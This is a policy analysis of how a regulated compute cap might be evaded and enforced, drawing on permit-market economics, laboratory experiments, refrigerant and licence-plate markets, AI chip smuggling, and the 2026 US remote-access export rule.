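Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, studied this price effect in a general model that covers both auctioned and free permits. He found that evasion lowers the permit price if regulators audit companies at random, or if the chance of an audit depends only on how many permits a company is missing. Evaders buy fewer permits than they need, which leaves more for everyone else.

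Under those conditions, evasion raises total compute use but does not misallocate it. An evader that wants another unit can buy a permit for it without changing its risk of an audit. It therefore uses compute until the last unit is worth the permit price, just as an honest company does.

This result does not hold under other audit rules. If inspectors concentrate on the largest users, as a compute regulator probably would, using an extra unit of compute raises an evader's risk of an audit even when the evader buys a permit for that unit. The evader then uses less compute than it otherwise would at that price, and some of the compute goes to less valuable uses. If buying permits instead makes a company look honest and lowers its risk of an audit, it may buy extra permits for that reason. Malik shows that the permit price could then be higher than it would be with perfect compliance, so a regulator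 can't conclude from a high price that enforcement is working.

He also warns that a single evader can have a large effect in a small market. In the example above, if inspectors caught the developer with a value of 100, it might decide evasion was too risky and bid honestly in the next auction. The price would then rise from 50 to 60, and the developer with a value of 60 would lose its permit even though its own business hadn't changed.

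### Which companies cheat the most?

When companies can trade permits, those with the most to gain from extra compute don't necessarily cheat the most, as Stranlund and Dhanda (1999) showed in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*.

In the model, the penalty rises with each missing permit. Suppose it is 300 for the first and increases by 50 for each one after that. With a 10% chance of detection and no concealment cost, the expected penalties for the first five are 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. If a permit costs 42, a developer saves money by leaving three units without permits but would lose money by leaving a fourth without one.

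A developer with profitable uses for 400 units therefore buys 397 permits, and one with uses for ten units buys seven. If the smaller developer finds a profitable use for an eleventh unit, it buys an eighth permit and still uses three units without permits. The value of compute determines how many units each developer uses, while the permit price and the enforcement it faces determine how many of them it uses without permits. If the price rises to 52, each developer uses five units without permits.

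A company chooses its number of missing permits, *m*, so that the permit price equals *d* × *F*′(*m*), where *F*′(*m*) is the penalty for one more missing permit. If the price is no higher than *d* × *F*′(0), the company complies fully. Neither condition depends on the company's own costs or on how many permits it started with.

Stranlund and Dhanda conclude that regulators gain nothing by auditing some companies more closely than others because of their technology or costs. If one company cheats more than another, it probably faces weaker enforcement. This assumes that companies care only about average profit, are too small to affect the permit price and buy at least some permits. With a flat penalty, as in the eight-bidder example, the theory predicts the total amount of evasion but not which companies will evade.

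A penalty that rises with each violation also creates a loophole, because each company's first few violations are the cheapest. A developer that split itself into ten subsidiaries could leave 30 units without permits instead of three, unless the regulator treated the subsidiaries as one company.

### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Economists have learned little about this theory from real permit markets. Stranlund noted in *The Economics of Enforcing Market-Based Pollution Control* (2011) that all available tests came from laboratories. In the US sulphur dioxide market, for example, the penalty set in 1990 was $2,000 a ton, rising with inflation. The lowest winning bid in the 1993 auction was $131, so even a 7% chance of detection would have made cheating unprofitable, and the largest plants had meters that measured emissions continuously. Almost every company complied, so there was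 little cheating to study.

*Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2004) describes 27 laboratory markets run with 153 students, eight at a time. The students made units of an imaginary product, which required permits they could buy and sell. Anyone who produced without enough permits risked a fine. Half the students earned 17 experimental dollars from their first unit, 16 from the second and so on. The others earned 16, then 14 and so on. Each session had 12 five-minute rounds, and students took home about $14 plus a $7 fee for showing up.

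The next year, Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights*, reported results from 36 markets, including some with enforcement strict enough that nobody should have cheated. The averages that appear in both papers are identical, so the second evidently reuses the data from the first and is not an independent test.

Without a cap, the eight students in a session could have made a total of 100 units. The table gives approximate results for each group of eight, calculated from the two papers' averages, for sessions where the permits were shared out about equally.

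| Enforcement | Chance of audit | Permits | Average price | Units made | Units without a permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 35% | 56 | 3.97 | 76 | 20 |
| Weak | 35% | 28 | 8.11 | 56 | 28 |
| Medium | 70% | 56 | 7.09 | 64 | 8 |
| Medium | 70% | 28 | 9.61 | 48 | 20 |
| Medium | 35% | 56 | 6.74 | 65 | 9 |
| Medium | 35% | 28 | 13.26 | 40 | 12 |
| Strong | 70% | 56 | 7.94 | 57 | 1 |
| Strong | 70% | 28 | 12.57 | 30 | 2 |

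Halving the number of permits increased cheating at every level of enforcement. It reduced production by about 27% under weak enforcement and about 47% under strong enforcement.

An auction result could also be misleading. With 28 permits, the average price was 8.11 under weak enforcement and 12.57 under strong enforcement, although the students could earn the same amounts from production in both cases.

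Stricter enforcement reduced cheating by less than it would have at a fixed permit price. In the 2004 analysis, moving from weak to medium enforcement directly reduced each student's violations by 1.69 units. But it also made students buy more permits, which raised the price by 2.56 and increased violations by about 0.31 units, leaving a net reduction of 1.38. Higher prices therefore cancelled 18% of the direct effect, compared with a theoretical prediction of 58%.

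The permit price had more effect on the decision to cheat at all. For one group of high-earning students, the estimated chance of cheating fell from 99% to 69% when enforcement became stricter. It would have fallen to 48% if the permit price had not risen. A compute regulator that cracked down on a few developers could have a similar problem, because those developers would buy more permits and the higher price would give the others more reason to evade.

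The two medium settings were used to test whether frequent audits with small fines work as well as rare audits with large ones. In Becker's model, the two are equivalent for people who care only about average income, because a 1% chance of paying 5,000 costs a developer the same on average as a 10% chance of paying 500. For people who dislike risk, raising the fine deters more than raising the chance of being caught by the same percentage, and the reverse is true for people who like risk.

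Murphy and Stranlund found no statistically significant difference between the two settings, but this is weak evidence that they are equivalent. With 28 permits, the average price was 9.61 in one setting and 13.26 in the other, though theory predicted about 8 in both. The 13.26 average is even higher than the price under strong enforcement. With only three sessions for each combination, a few unusual groups could hide a real difference or create a false one.

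The experiments support Stranlund and Dhanda's main prediction more clearly. When students could trade permits, those who earned more from production had almost exactly the same number of violations as those who earned less. When Murphy and Stranlund gave students fixed limits that they could not trade, high earners exceeded their limits by about two units more than low earners did, on average. Total violations were also lower with trading in seven of the eight comparisons with fixed limits, though sometimes only slightly. The exception was weak enforcement with 56 permits, where total violations were about 20 with trading and 16 without it. Andrew Keeler had shown in 1991 that tradable permits could in theory produce more violations than fixed limits.

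Other laboratory results have contradicted the standard models. *The Regulatory Choice of Noncompliance in the Lab* (Caffera and Chávez, 2016) found that allowing violations could reduce emissions and raise the permit price. An AI developer's situation would also differ greatly from that of students with $14 at stake. A developer would have to guess the chance of an audit, which the students knew exactly, and would also have lawyers, investors and a reputation to think about.

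### Do auctions invite more evasion than free permits?

A company gains as much from evading when it receives its permits free as when it has to buy them, because it can sell the free permits and evade.

Suppose *e* is 55 and permits sell for 40. A developer that values compute at 100 makes 60 if it buys a permit and 45 if it evades. If it receives the permit free, it makes 100 by using it, or 85 by selling it for 40 and evading. In both cases, evading leaves it 15 worse off. If *e* fell to 25 while the price stayed at 40, evading would leave it 15 better off in both cases.

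This argument requires a working resale market. Suppose a buyer has to pay 45 for a permit, including a broker's fee, while a seller receives 35. If *e* is 40, a developer without a permit will evade, but one with a free permit will keep it and comply.

If companies cannot resell permits, giving permits away can cause more evasion than auctioning them. Suppose the regulator gives five permits to the developers with values of 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20, perhaps because they were the largest users in the past. The developers with values of 100, 90 and 70 have no permits. With *e* at 55, all three evade, and total use rises to eight units. If the regulator had auctioned the same five permits, no one would have evaded. Malik makes a related point about schemes that allow trading only at periodic auctions. Each company's limit is fixed between auctions, so the companies that most need extra compute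 have the most reason to cheat.

Lack of cash is a better argument against auctions. A start-up might value compute at 70 but be unable to raise 40 to buy a permit before its revenue arrives. Its *e* would still be 55, because if caught it could lose chips worth far more than the permit's price. It would evade because 70 is more than 55, although it would have complied with a free permit. Letting it pay in instalments would solve this without giving permits away.

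Free permits would not help if the start-up had almost nothing to lose. If a fine could take at most 100 from it, its expected cost of evasion would be only 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15. Selling the permit would give it another 40 to lose, but this would raise the expected cost only to 19, so it would still do better to sell the permit and evade.

Companies might also feel more entitled to break a rule they consider unfair. In the model, reluctance to break the law adds to *e*. If that reluctance were worth 10 to a developer and an auction removed it, the developer would start cheating at a lower permit price. But newcomers might feel just as resentful if the government gave free permits to their established rivals.

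In Murphy and Stranlund's experiments, students whom theory expected to buy permits had more violations than those expected to sell, by 0.87 units in the 2004 analysis and 0.65 in the 2005 one, although theory predicted no difference. Sellers may have become attached to the permits they already had, which economists call an endowment effect, but the researchers did not design the experiments to test this. Almost every developer would be a buyer in an auction, so there might be somewhat more cheating than theory predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because all the students received their first permits free.

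When one company can influence the permit price, the number of permits it receives at the start can affect compliance throughout the market (Chavez and Stranlund, 2003). A developer with many spare free permits gains from a high price and may hold some back to raise it, which makes evasion more tempting for everyone else. A large developer that has to buy its permits at auction would rather keep the price low. Because the compute market is so concentrated, auctioning permits could therefore lead to less evasion than giving them away.

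Evasion can also weaken a dominant company. *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (Malik, 2001) showed that some cheating may benefit society by reducing the harm from market power. In the earlier hoarding example, an incumbent tried to shut out a rival by raising the permit price to $5 per chip-hour. If the rival could evade for $4, the incumbent would spend billions on permits it did not need, and the rival would still run its chips.

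## What have other scarce permits and chip controls shown about evasion?

No government has capped compute, so evidence on evasion must come from other markets. Limits on refrigerant gases, car licence plates and sulphur dioxide emissions have all made permits expensive. US controls on AI chips are a closer match in some ways, but they mostly bar certain buyers instead of charging them a price.

### Refrigerant gases in the European Union

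Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are refrigerants used in many air conditioners and commercial freezers, and they warm the climate far more per tonne than carbon dioxide does. Since 2015, the EU has limited the amount of HFCs that companies may put on its market each year, measured in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming). The limit fell by about a third in one year, from 93% of its starting level in 2017 to 63% in 2018. The EU gave out the quotas for free, mostly to companies that had sold HFCs before.

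A kilogram of R-404A, a blend common in supermarket freezers, counts as about 3.9 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and a kilogram of R-134a, common in car air conditioning, counts as 1.4 tonnes. If the right to sell one tonne is worth €10, it adds €39 to the price of a kilogram of R-404A and €14 to that of R-134a. Prices of the main HFCs rose severalfold during 2017, when companies stocked up before the cut, and peaked in 2018. R-404A rose the most, to roughly ten times its 2014 price on some measures.

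Reports of illegal imports followed, but estimates of the amount differ widely. *Doors Wide Open* (2019), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, compared customs records with the available quota and estimated that 16.3 million tonnes entered the EU outside the quota in 2018, about 16% of that year's limit. The consultancy Oxera, working for the European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee, a producers' group, used gaps between Chinese export records and European import records to estimate the illegal trade at up to 34 million tonnes, about a third of the limit. Official figures from the European Environment Agency showed sales close to or below the quota.

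The official figures come from companies' own reports, which leave out smugglers, so they are of little use for estimating illegal trade. The campaign group's method finds only gas declared to customs. The producers' figure is an upper limit, because export and import records can also disagree when traders classify a shipment differently or send it on to another country. Both groups also had an interest in the result, since the campaigners wanted stricter enforcement and the producers were losing sales to smugglers. The range of 16% to 33% is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the problem and could be too high or too low.

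If the campaigners were right, officials already had the records they needed to find much of the illegal gas. But in 2018 customs officers had no way to check each shipment against the importer's remaining quota before letting it through.

The main EU-wide penalty was also poorly suited to smugglers. A company that exceeded its quota lost twice the excess from its next allocation, but a smuggler without a quota had no allocation to reduce. National governments set their own fines, which varied widely. In 2024 the EU required every member state to set its maximum fine at at least five times the market value of the gas.

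HFC prices fell after 2018, although the limit stayed at 63% until the end of 2020. Smuggling could explain this, since illegal gas adds to supply. But companies were also selling the stocks they had built up in 2017, and many users were switching to gases with a smaller warming effect. If compute permit prices fell under an unchanged cap, a regulator would have the same difficulty telling evasion from better technology.

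Like refrigerant, chips are small, valuable and resellable. Illegal refrigerant is very hard to tell from legal refrigerant once it is in a freezer, but a smuggled chip keeps drawing power for years, and a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. A regulator that misses the chips at the border therefore has another chance to find them, at least if they end up in a large data centre within its reach.

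### Shanghai's licence plates

Shanghai has auctioned a limited number of car licence plates since the 1990s. The average winning bid passed 90,000 yuan (about $14,500) in early 2013, more than the price of many small cars. The city then restricted how high people could bid.

Shanghai auctioned its license plates, but many residents registered their cars in other provinces, where plates cost little. By the mid-2010s, city officials estimated that more than a million cars based in Shanghai had outside plates, compared with two to three million with local ones. The count depends on how many days a car must spend in the city to count as based there, but roughly a quarter of the cars based there lacked a Shanghai plate.

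Outside plates were easy to detect because a plate shows where the car is registered, but owning a car with one was legal, so there was usually nothing to punish. The city instead made these plates less useful by banning the cars from elevated expressways at rush hour. It lengthened the hours in 2016 and extended the ban to many central roads in 2021. A driver who broke the ban could expect a fine of about 200 yuan, so 90,000 yuan would have paid for about 450 fines, though drivers also received penalty points on their licences.

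The option of buying an outside plate limits what a Shanghai plate can sell for. Suppose a driver values having a car in the city at 150,000 yuan. If an outside plate costs 5,000 yuan and the driver would pay 60,000 yuan to avoid the driving bans that come with it, the driver will bid at most 65,000 yuan for a local plate. The auction price therefore measures how much worse the outside plate is, and is a poor measure of how much people want cars.

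A compute cap in one country would have the same weakness if developers could rent data centres abroad. The regulator might know about every such contract but have no power to stop it. Singapore, which also auctions the right to own a car, largely avoids this problem by banning its residents from driving foreign-registered cars in the country.

### Sulphur dioxide from American power plants

The US sulphur dioxide programme had very little evasion, even when permits were expensive. It covered the largest and dirtiest coal plants from 1995 and most other fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Plants metered their smokestacks continuously and sent the data to EPA every quarter. When a meter failed, the operator had to fill the gap with an estimate that became less favourable the longer the fault lasted, so plants could not save money by leaving a meter broken.

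EPA compared each plant's emissions with its allowances at the end of each year. In most years it found no shortfalls, or only small ones at a handful of plants. This is much better evidence than the HFC estimates, because EPA measured the emissions directly instead of inferring them from gaps in trade records.

The price of an allowance rose from around $150 in early 2003 to about $1,600 in late 2005. By then inflation had raised the penalty to roughly $3,000 a ton, and a plant that was short also had to give up an allowance from the next year. At the peak, cheating on one ton would therefore have saved $1,600 if nobody noticed and cost about $4,600 if EPA found out, so it would have paid only if the chance of detection was below 35%. The tenfold price rise made cheating much more tempting, but the meters kept the actual chance of detection far above that level.

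In 2005, plants emitted about 10.2 million tons, although EPA had issued only about 9.5 million allowances for that year. The excess was legal because companies could use allowances they had saved from earlier years. Similarly, if a compute regulator let developers save permits, use above the annual cap would not prove evasion.

Like a power plant, a large data centre stays in one place and belongs to a company with a lot to lose, which helps a regulator. Its heavy electricity use also helps, but a power meter only shows that chips are running, whereas a smokestack meter measures the emissions the law limits. Many power companies could also pass the cost of allowances on to their customers, so they had less reason to cheat than an AI developer might.

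### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says smuggling has given China illegal access to advanced chips and eroded the American lead.

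In another CNAS report, published in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other fragmentary evidence because no agency counts chips after export.

In July 2025, the Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. A rack of eight B200s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, sold there for up to about $489,000, roughly 50% more than a similar rack cost in the United States. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, though the trade also included older and cheaper models.

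These prices imply that a B200 cost about $41,000 in the United States and $61,000 in China, a premium of $20,000. If the chip runs constantly for five years and the buyer wants a 10% return, the premium adds about 60 cents to the hourly cost. That is small compared with the $3 permit price in earlier examples, especially since a B200 has more than twice the processing performance of an H100.

The premium also gives a rough estimate of how often dealers must be caught to make the trade unprofitable. US law allows a civil fine of twice the value of the goods. A dealer who buys a chip for $41,000 gains $20,000 if the sale succeeds. If investigators seize the chip and impose a fine of $82,000, the dealer loses $123,000. The trade makes money on average if the chance of detection is below about 14%. This leaves out the dealer's other costs and the risk of up to 20 years in prison for each violation,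 so the real threshold is probably lower.

Detection was probably well below that in some places. BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. Although prosecutions became more common in 2025, they came long after the shipments:

- In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports to China that included 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.
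- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The exports and attempted exports ran from October 2024 to May 2025.
- In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to a US server maker. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that many of these went on to China.

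The last case alone involves more than 15 times as much money as the Texas one, so an estimate of smuggling based on prosecutions at the end of 2025 would have been far too low. Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, and a rise in their number can mean more smuggling, better policing, or both.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries, which was much simpler than smuggling them. Until November 2026, many lawyers considered such rentals lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology.

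According to Tolomia (2026), BIS issued guidance in May 2026 stating that selling the chips themselves to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had required a licence since 2023, wherever the subsidiary was. A Chinese developer could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia from someone else, but buying the same chip for its own data centre there required a licence.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The article suggests that some of the chips may also have gone on to China, so import figures cannot distinguish chips rented to Chinese customers from chips smuggled into China.

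ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Its April estimate, made before it built a new model, was more than a third. For compute that can train the most advanced AI, it still estimates the share at about a third, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, which implies a total of about 3.6 million for frontier training. ChinaTalk says its figures are illustrative.

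The rented chips are equivalent to more than eight times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. The comparison is loose because the figures are nearly two years apart and smuggled chips accumulate, but it suggests rental was a major source of restricted compute, perhaps a larger one than smuggling. Rental may also have held down the price of smuggled chips, since a company that can rent a chip in Malaysia will pay only a limited premium to have one in China.

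According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Such sites are far easier to find than chips scattered among small dealers, but finding them does not reveal who is using the chips. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers would have had to rent or smuggle those chips, but the models alone are not enough to tell which.

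### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the US government moved to stop evasion through rented compute. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

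The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which matches ChinaTalk's figure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one.

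The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre that starts providing this much compute to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change of use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check their customers, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

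BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls. These threats matter because an American regulator cannot easily fine a foreign data centre, but it can cut off the supply of new chips.

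BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already covered overseas rental, though Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. The dispute could change the measured amount of evasion even if no chips move. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents were mostly rented lawfully under the older reading, but many of those rentals may have been in breach for years under the new one.

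The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If that rate held throughout, stopping half would delay it by about half a year.

The largest gap may be an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company that has a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance. BIS would have to check whether the chips at those sites were used to recommend videos or to train AI models.

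Politics may weaken enforcement too. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. Megaspeed has said it takes US export law "extremely seriously", according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

*Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia after affair scandal* (Orton, Newsweek, 2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November. Media reports had alleged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for China. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion about the spying allegation, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (The Korea Times, 2026), which also describes growing support in Congress for tighter chip controls. ChinaTalk later wrote that President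 Trump had successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and it doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule.

### What a smuggling premium can tell a permit regulator

The $20,000 premium on a B200 shows what Chinese developers without an export licence were willing to pay to evade the controls, and some of them would probably have paid more. It is not an estimate of what a compute permit would cost, because any developer can bid under a permit scheme, whereas these developers could not buy an export licence at any price. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

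Exporters can sell some advanced chips to China with a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. It also capped sales to China at 50% of the volume sold in the United States. A 25% tariff applies to advanced chips that enter the United States on the way to foreign customers, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States before sending them to China, so a licensed buyer may pay the tariff.

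This arrangement comes closer to a permit scheme because it limits quantity and charges for each chip. But officials set the charge and choose who gets a licence, so the charge does not rise when more companies want chips, and a company whose application fails cannot get a licence by paying more. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without action. The applications are useful evidence of how many chips the companies wanted, but not of what they would have bid.

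The premium is still a useful measure of how hard evasion is. If a developer under a compute cap could buy from the same dealers on the same terms, it would not pay much more than 60 cents an hour for a permit to run a B200. Honest developers might pay more, but the regulator could not expect a $3 permit price to hold. A domestic regulator should be able to make evasion more expensive than this, because it can inspect data centres and fine their owners.

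A rising premium would suggest that chips were becoming harder to smuggle, but it could also mean that more companies wanted them. If the new rule cuts off rental, some customers will probably turn to smuggled chips and drive up the premium, even if smuggling gets no harder. A regulator would need estimates of both the number of smuggled chips and their price to tell which explanation was right.

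### Does price or detection drive evasion?

| Market | Price or premium | What inspectors could see | Use outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Rose about tenfold from 2003 to 2005 | Hourly emissions from each plant | Almost none |
| HFCs | Rose severalfold in 2017 and 2018 | Customs records, without a quota check at the border | Estimates of 16% to 33% of the limit in 2018 |
| Shanghai plates | Above 90,000 yuan in early 2013 | Every plate, but outside plates were legal | More than a million cars |
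| Smuggled AI chips | About 50% premium in 2025 | Few chips after export | 10,000 to several hundred thousand in 2024 |

Sulphur dioxide emissions stayed within the cap in 2005, even though allowances cost ten times as much as they had two years earlier. HFC prices rose by a roughly similar factor, but inspectors were much less able to find illegal gas than excess sulphur dioxide emissions, and reports of smuggling spread. This suggests that a high price causes evasion mainly when detection is weak. In Murphy and Stranlund's laboratory markets, halving the number of permits also added far more violations under weak enforcement than under strong enforcement.

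The effects of price and detection are hard to separate, because cheating pays only when the permit price exceeds the expected cost of evasion, which partly depends on detection. With meters on every smokestack, the price could rise tenfold and stay below that cost. A smaller increase may have been enough to make smuggling pay where there were few checks on each shipment. In 2014, when HFCs were cheap, smugglers had much less reason to exploit the same weak borders.

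Shanghai complicates this account because its inspectors could easily see the outside plates. Better monitoring cannot reduce a use that is legal, so the outcome depended on whether the law covered those plates. The same was true of rented chips before November 2026.

Four markets are too few to measure how much each cause matters, and they differ in other ways too. Courts could easily enforce penalties against American power companies, while many buyers of smuggled chips are in China, where a US fine is hard to collect. Following one market where monitoring improved while the limit stayed the same would be more informative. The EU has since moved towards automatic customs checks of HFC shipments, but it has also tightened the limit, so the effect of the checks will be hard to isolate.

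The evidence suggests that a compute cap would be easiest to enforce at large data centres, where a regulator could install meters and hold a known owner responsible. Enforcement looks much harder for loose chips and for data centres in countries outside the cap. A regulator that expects permit prices to rise would be wise to register chips and reach agreements with other governments before tightening the cap, because both take longer than issuing fewer permits.

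## How should audits and penalties respond to a rising permit price?

A fixed fine deters evasion less as the permit price rises. In the eight-developer example, the fine for a missing permit was $500 million and concealment cost $5 million. At a permit price of *p* million dollars, buying is cheaper than evading only if the chance of detection is at least (*p* − 5)/500.

| Permit price | Detection needed with a fine of 500 | Fine needed with 10% detection |
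|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 350 |
| 55 | 10% | 500 |
| 105 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 205 | 40% | 2,000 |
| 505 | 100% | 5,000 |

Once the price passes 505, a fine of 500 cannot deter evasion, because a developer would save money by evading even if it paid the fine every time.

The regulator could raise the fine or inspect more often whenever the permit price rose, but both take time. Legislatures seldom revisit fines, and inspectors need training. Yet the permit price rose 50% in a year in the earlier example of growing demand.

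### Penalties paid in permits

A penalty paid in permits rises with the price automatically. Suppose a developer caught with one permit missing must surrender *m* permits, including the one it should have had. The expected cost of evasion is then

*e* = *d* × *m* × *p* + *c*

and evasion pays only if *p* is greater than *e*, which means

*p* × (1 − *d* × *m*) > *c*

If *d* × *m* is at least 1, the left side is zero or negative, so evasion never pays, whatever the price. A penalty of four permits for one therefore works at any price if the chance of detection is at least 25%. If detection is only 10%, *m* has to be at least 10.

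If the detection probability *d* times the penalty multiple *m* is below 1, evasion pays once the permit price exceeds *c*/(1 − *d* × *m*), where *c* is the cost of concealment. With 10% detection, a four-for-one penalty and a concealment cost of 5, the threshold is 5/0.6, or about 8.3. The fixed fine of 500 was a much better deterrent, since evasion did not pay until the price reached 55. At a price of 8.3, the four penalty permits cost only 33, and they don't cost as much as the fine until the price reaches 125.

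The auction price would also stop rising at about 8.3, because no developer would bid more than the cost of evading. All eight developers value compute at 20 or more, so they would all use it however few permits the regulator sold.

A regulator that doubts it can reach 25% detection could charge both penalties. If evaders owe the fine of 500 as well as the four permits, evasion pays only when the permit price exceeds (0.1 × 500 + 5)/0.6, or about 92. The fine also provides some deterrence when permits are cheap.

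A penalty paid in permits could be too small if the permit price falls before the developer is caught. If a permit cost 100 when the developer evaded and 20 when inspectors caught it, a penalty of four permits would cost it 80, less than obeying the law would have. The regulator can prevent this by basing the penalty on whichever price is higher. Paying a large penalty in permits would also drive up the price for honest companies. A developer that hid a training run needing 700 permits would have to buy 2,800, which is 28% of the 10,000-permit cap in the earlier example. The regulator could instead take 700 permits out of the developer's future supply, to make up for the extra compute, and collect the rest in cash.

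### What carbon markets charge

California and RGGI, the carbon market of eastern US states, both set penalties in allowances. The EU Emissions Trading System fines companies and also makes them hand over the missing allowances later, as the US sulphur dioxide programme did. The table leaves out concealment costs.

| Market | Penalty for each missing allowance | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California | Four allowances, including the missing one | 25% at any price |
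| RGGI | Three allowances | 33% at any price |
| EU | €100, plus the missing allowance | 33% at a price of €50, 50% at €100, 67% at €200 |

The true figures are a little lower because the EU fine has risen with inflation since 2013. The fine has not tracked the allowance price, which briefly passed €100 in early 2023.

These penalties are modest because the regulators already know how much most companies emit. Power plants in RGGI measure the gas in their smokestacks. Most EU plants calculate emissions from the fuel they burn, and independent verifiers check the figures. When a company reports 1,000 tonnes and hands in 900 allowances, the regulator can see the shortfall in its account without investigating. If the chance of detection is 90%, a four-for-one penalty costs an evader an average of 3.6 times the permit price for each missing allowance.

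A registered data centre with working meters would be in a similar position, so a compute regulator could reasonably copy California's multiple for such a centre. The regulator could not rely on the same multiple for chips it does not know about.

### Why not make the penalty enormous?

A company can lose only what it owns, which limits how far a regulator can make up for a low chance of detection with a larger penalty. If the chance is 1%, the penalty would have to be 100 permits for each one missing. At $3 per chip-hour, the 700 permits for the hidden training run would cost $2.1 billion, and even a ten-for-one penalty would be $21 billion. A developer worth $5 billion could pay for only about 2.4 permits for each one missing, so the chance of detection would have to reach 42% to deter it. Once the likely penalty exceeds what the company owns, further evasion costs it nothing extra.

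The regulator can partly solve this problem by making a parent company liable, requiring a deposit, or prosecuting executives personally. Seizing the chips helps only if the company owns them outright, since otherwise the loss may fall on a lender. Deposits are hardest on small developers, which an auction already puts at a disadvantage.

Courts may also refuse to impose a very large penalty. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and in 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. Judges may also demand stronger evidence for larger penalties. Suppose inspectors find 20% of violations, and courts uphold 90% of five-for-one penalties but only 40% of ten-for-one penalties. Doubling the penalty from five-for-one to ten-for-one would then lower the expected penalty from 0.9 permits to 0.8.

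The courts would have a point, because inspectors make mistakes. If honest developers face a chance *f* of a wrongful penalty, buying a permit doesn't fully protect them, and deterrence requires *m* × (*d* − *f*) ≥ 1, where *m* is the penalty as a multiple of the permit price and *d* is the chance of detection. With a 10% chance of detection and a 2% chance of a wrongful penalty, *m* has to be at least 12.5 instead of 10.

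Governments are the most difficult evaders to penalise, because a regulator cannot easily fine its own defence ministry and no international court could collect a fine from the United States or China. Plan A therefore replaces fines with a threat. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its own in Canada under the same arrangement. If either country caught the other cheating, it could destroy the other's data centres and stop the messages.

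This penalty is enormous, but it has to come quickly. Forethought warns that if detection took several days, a country might already have developed far more powerful AI, or have copied the model elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed.

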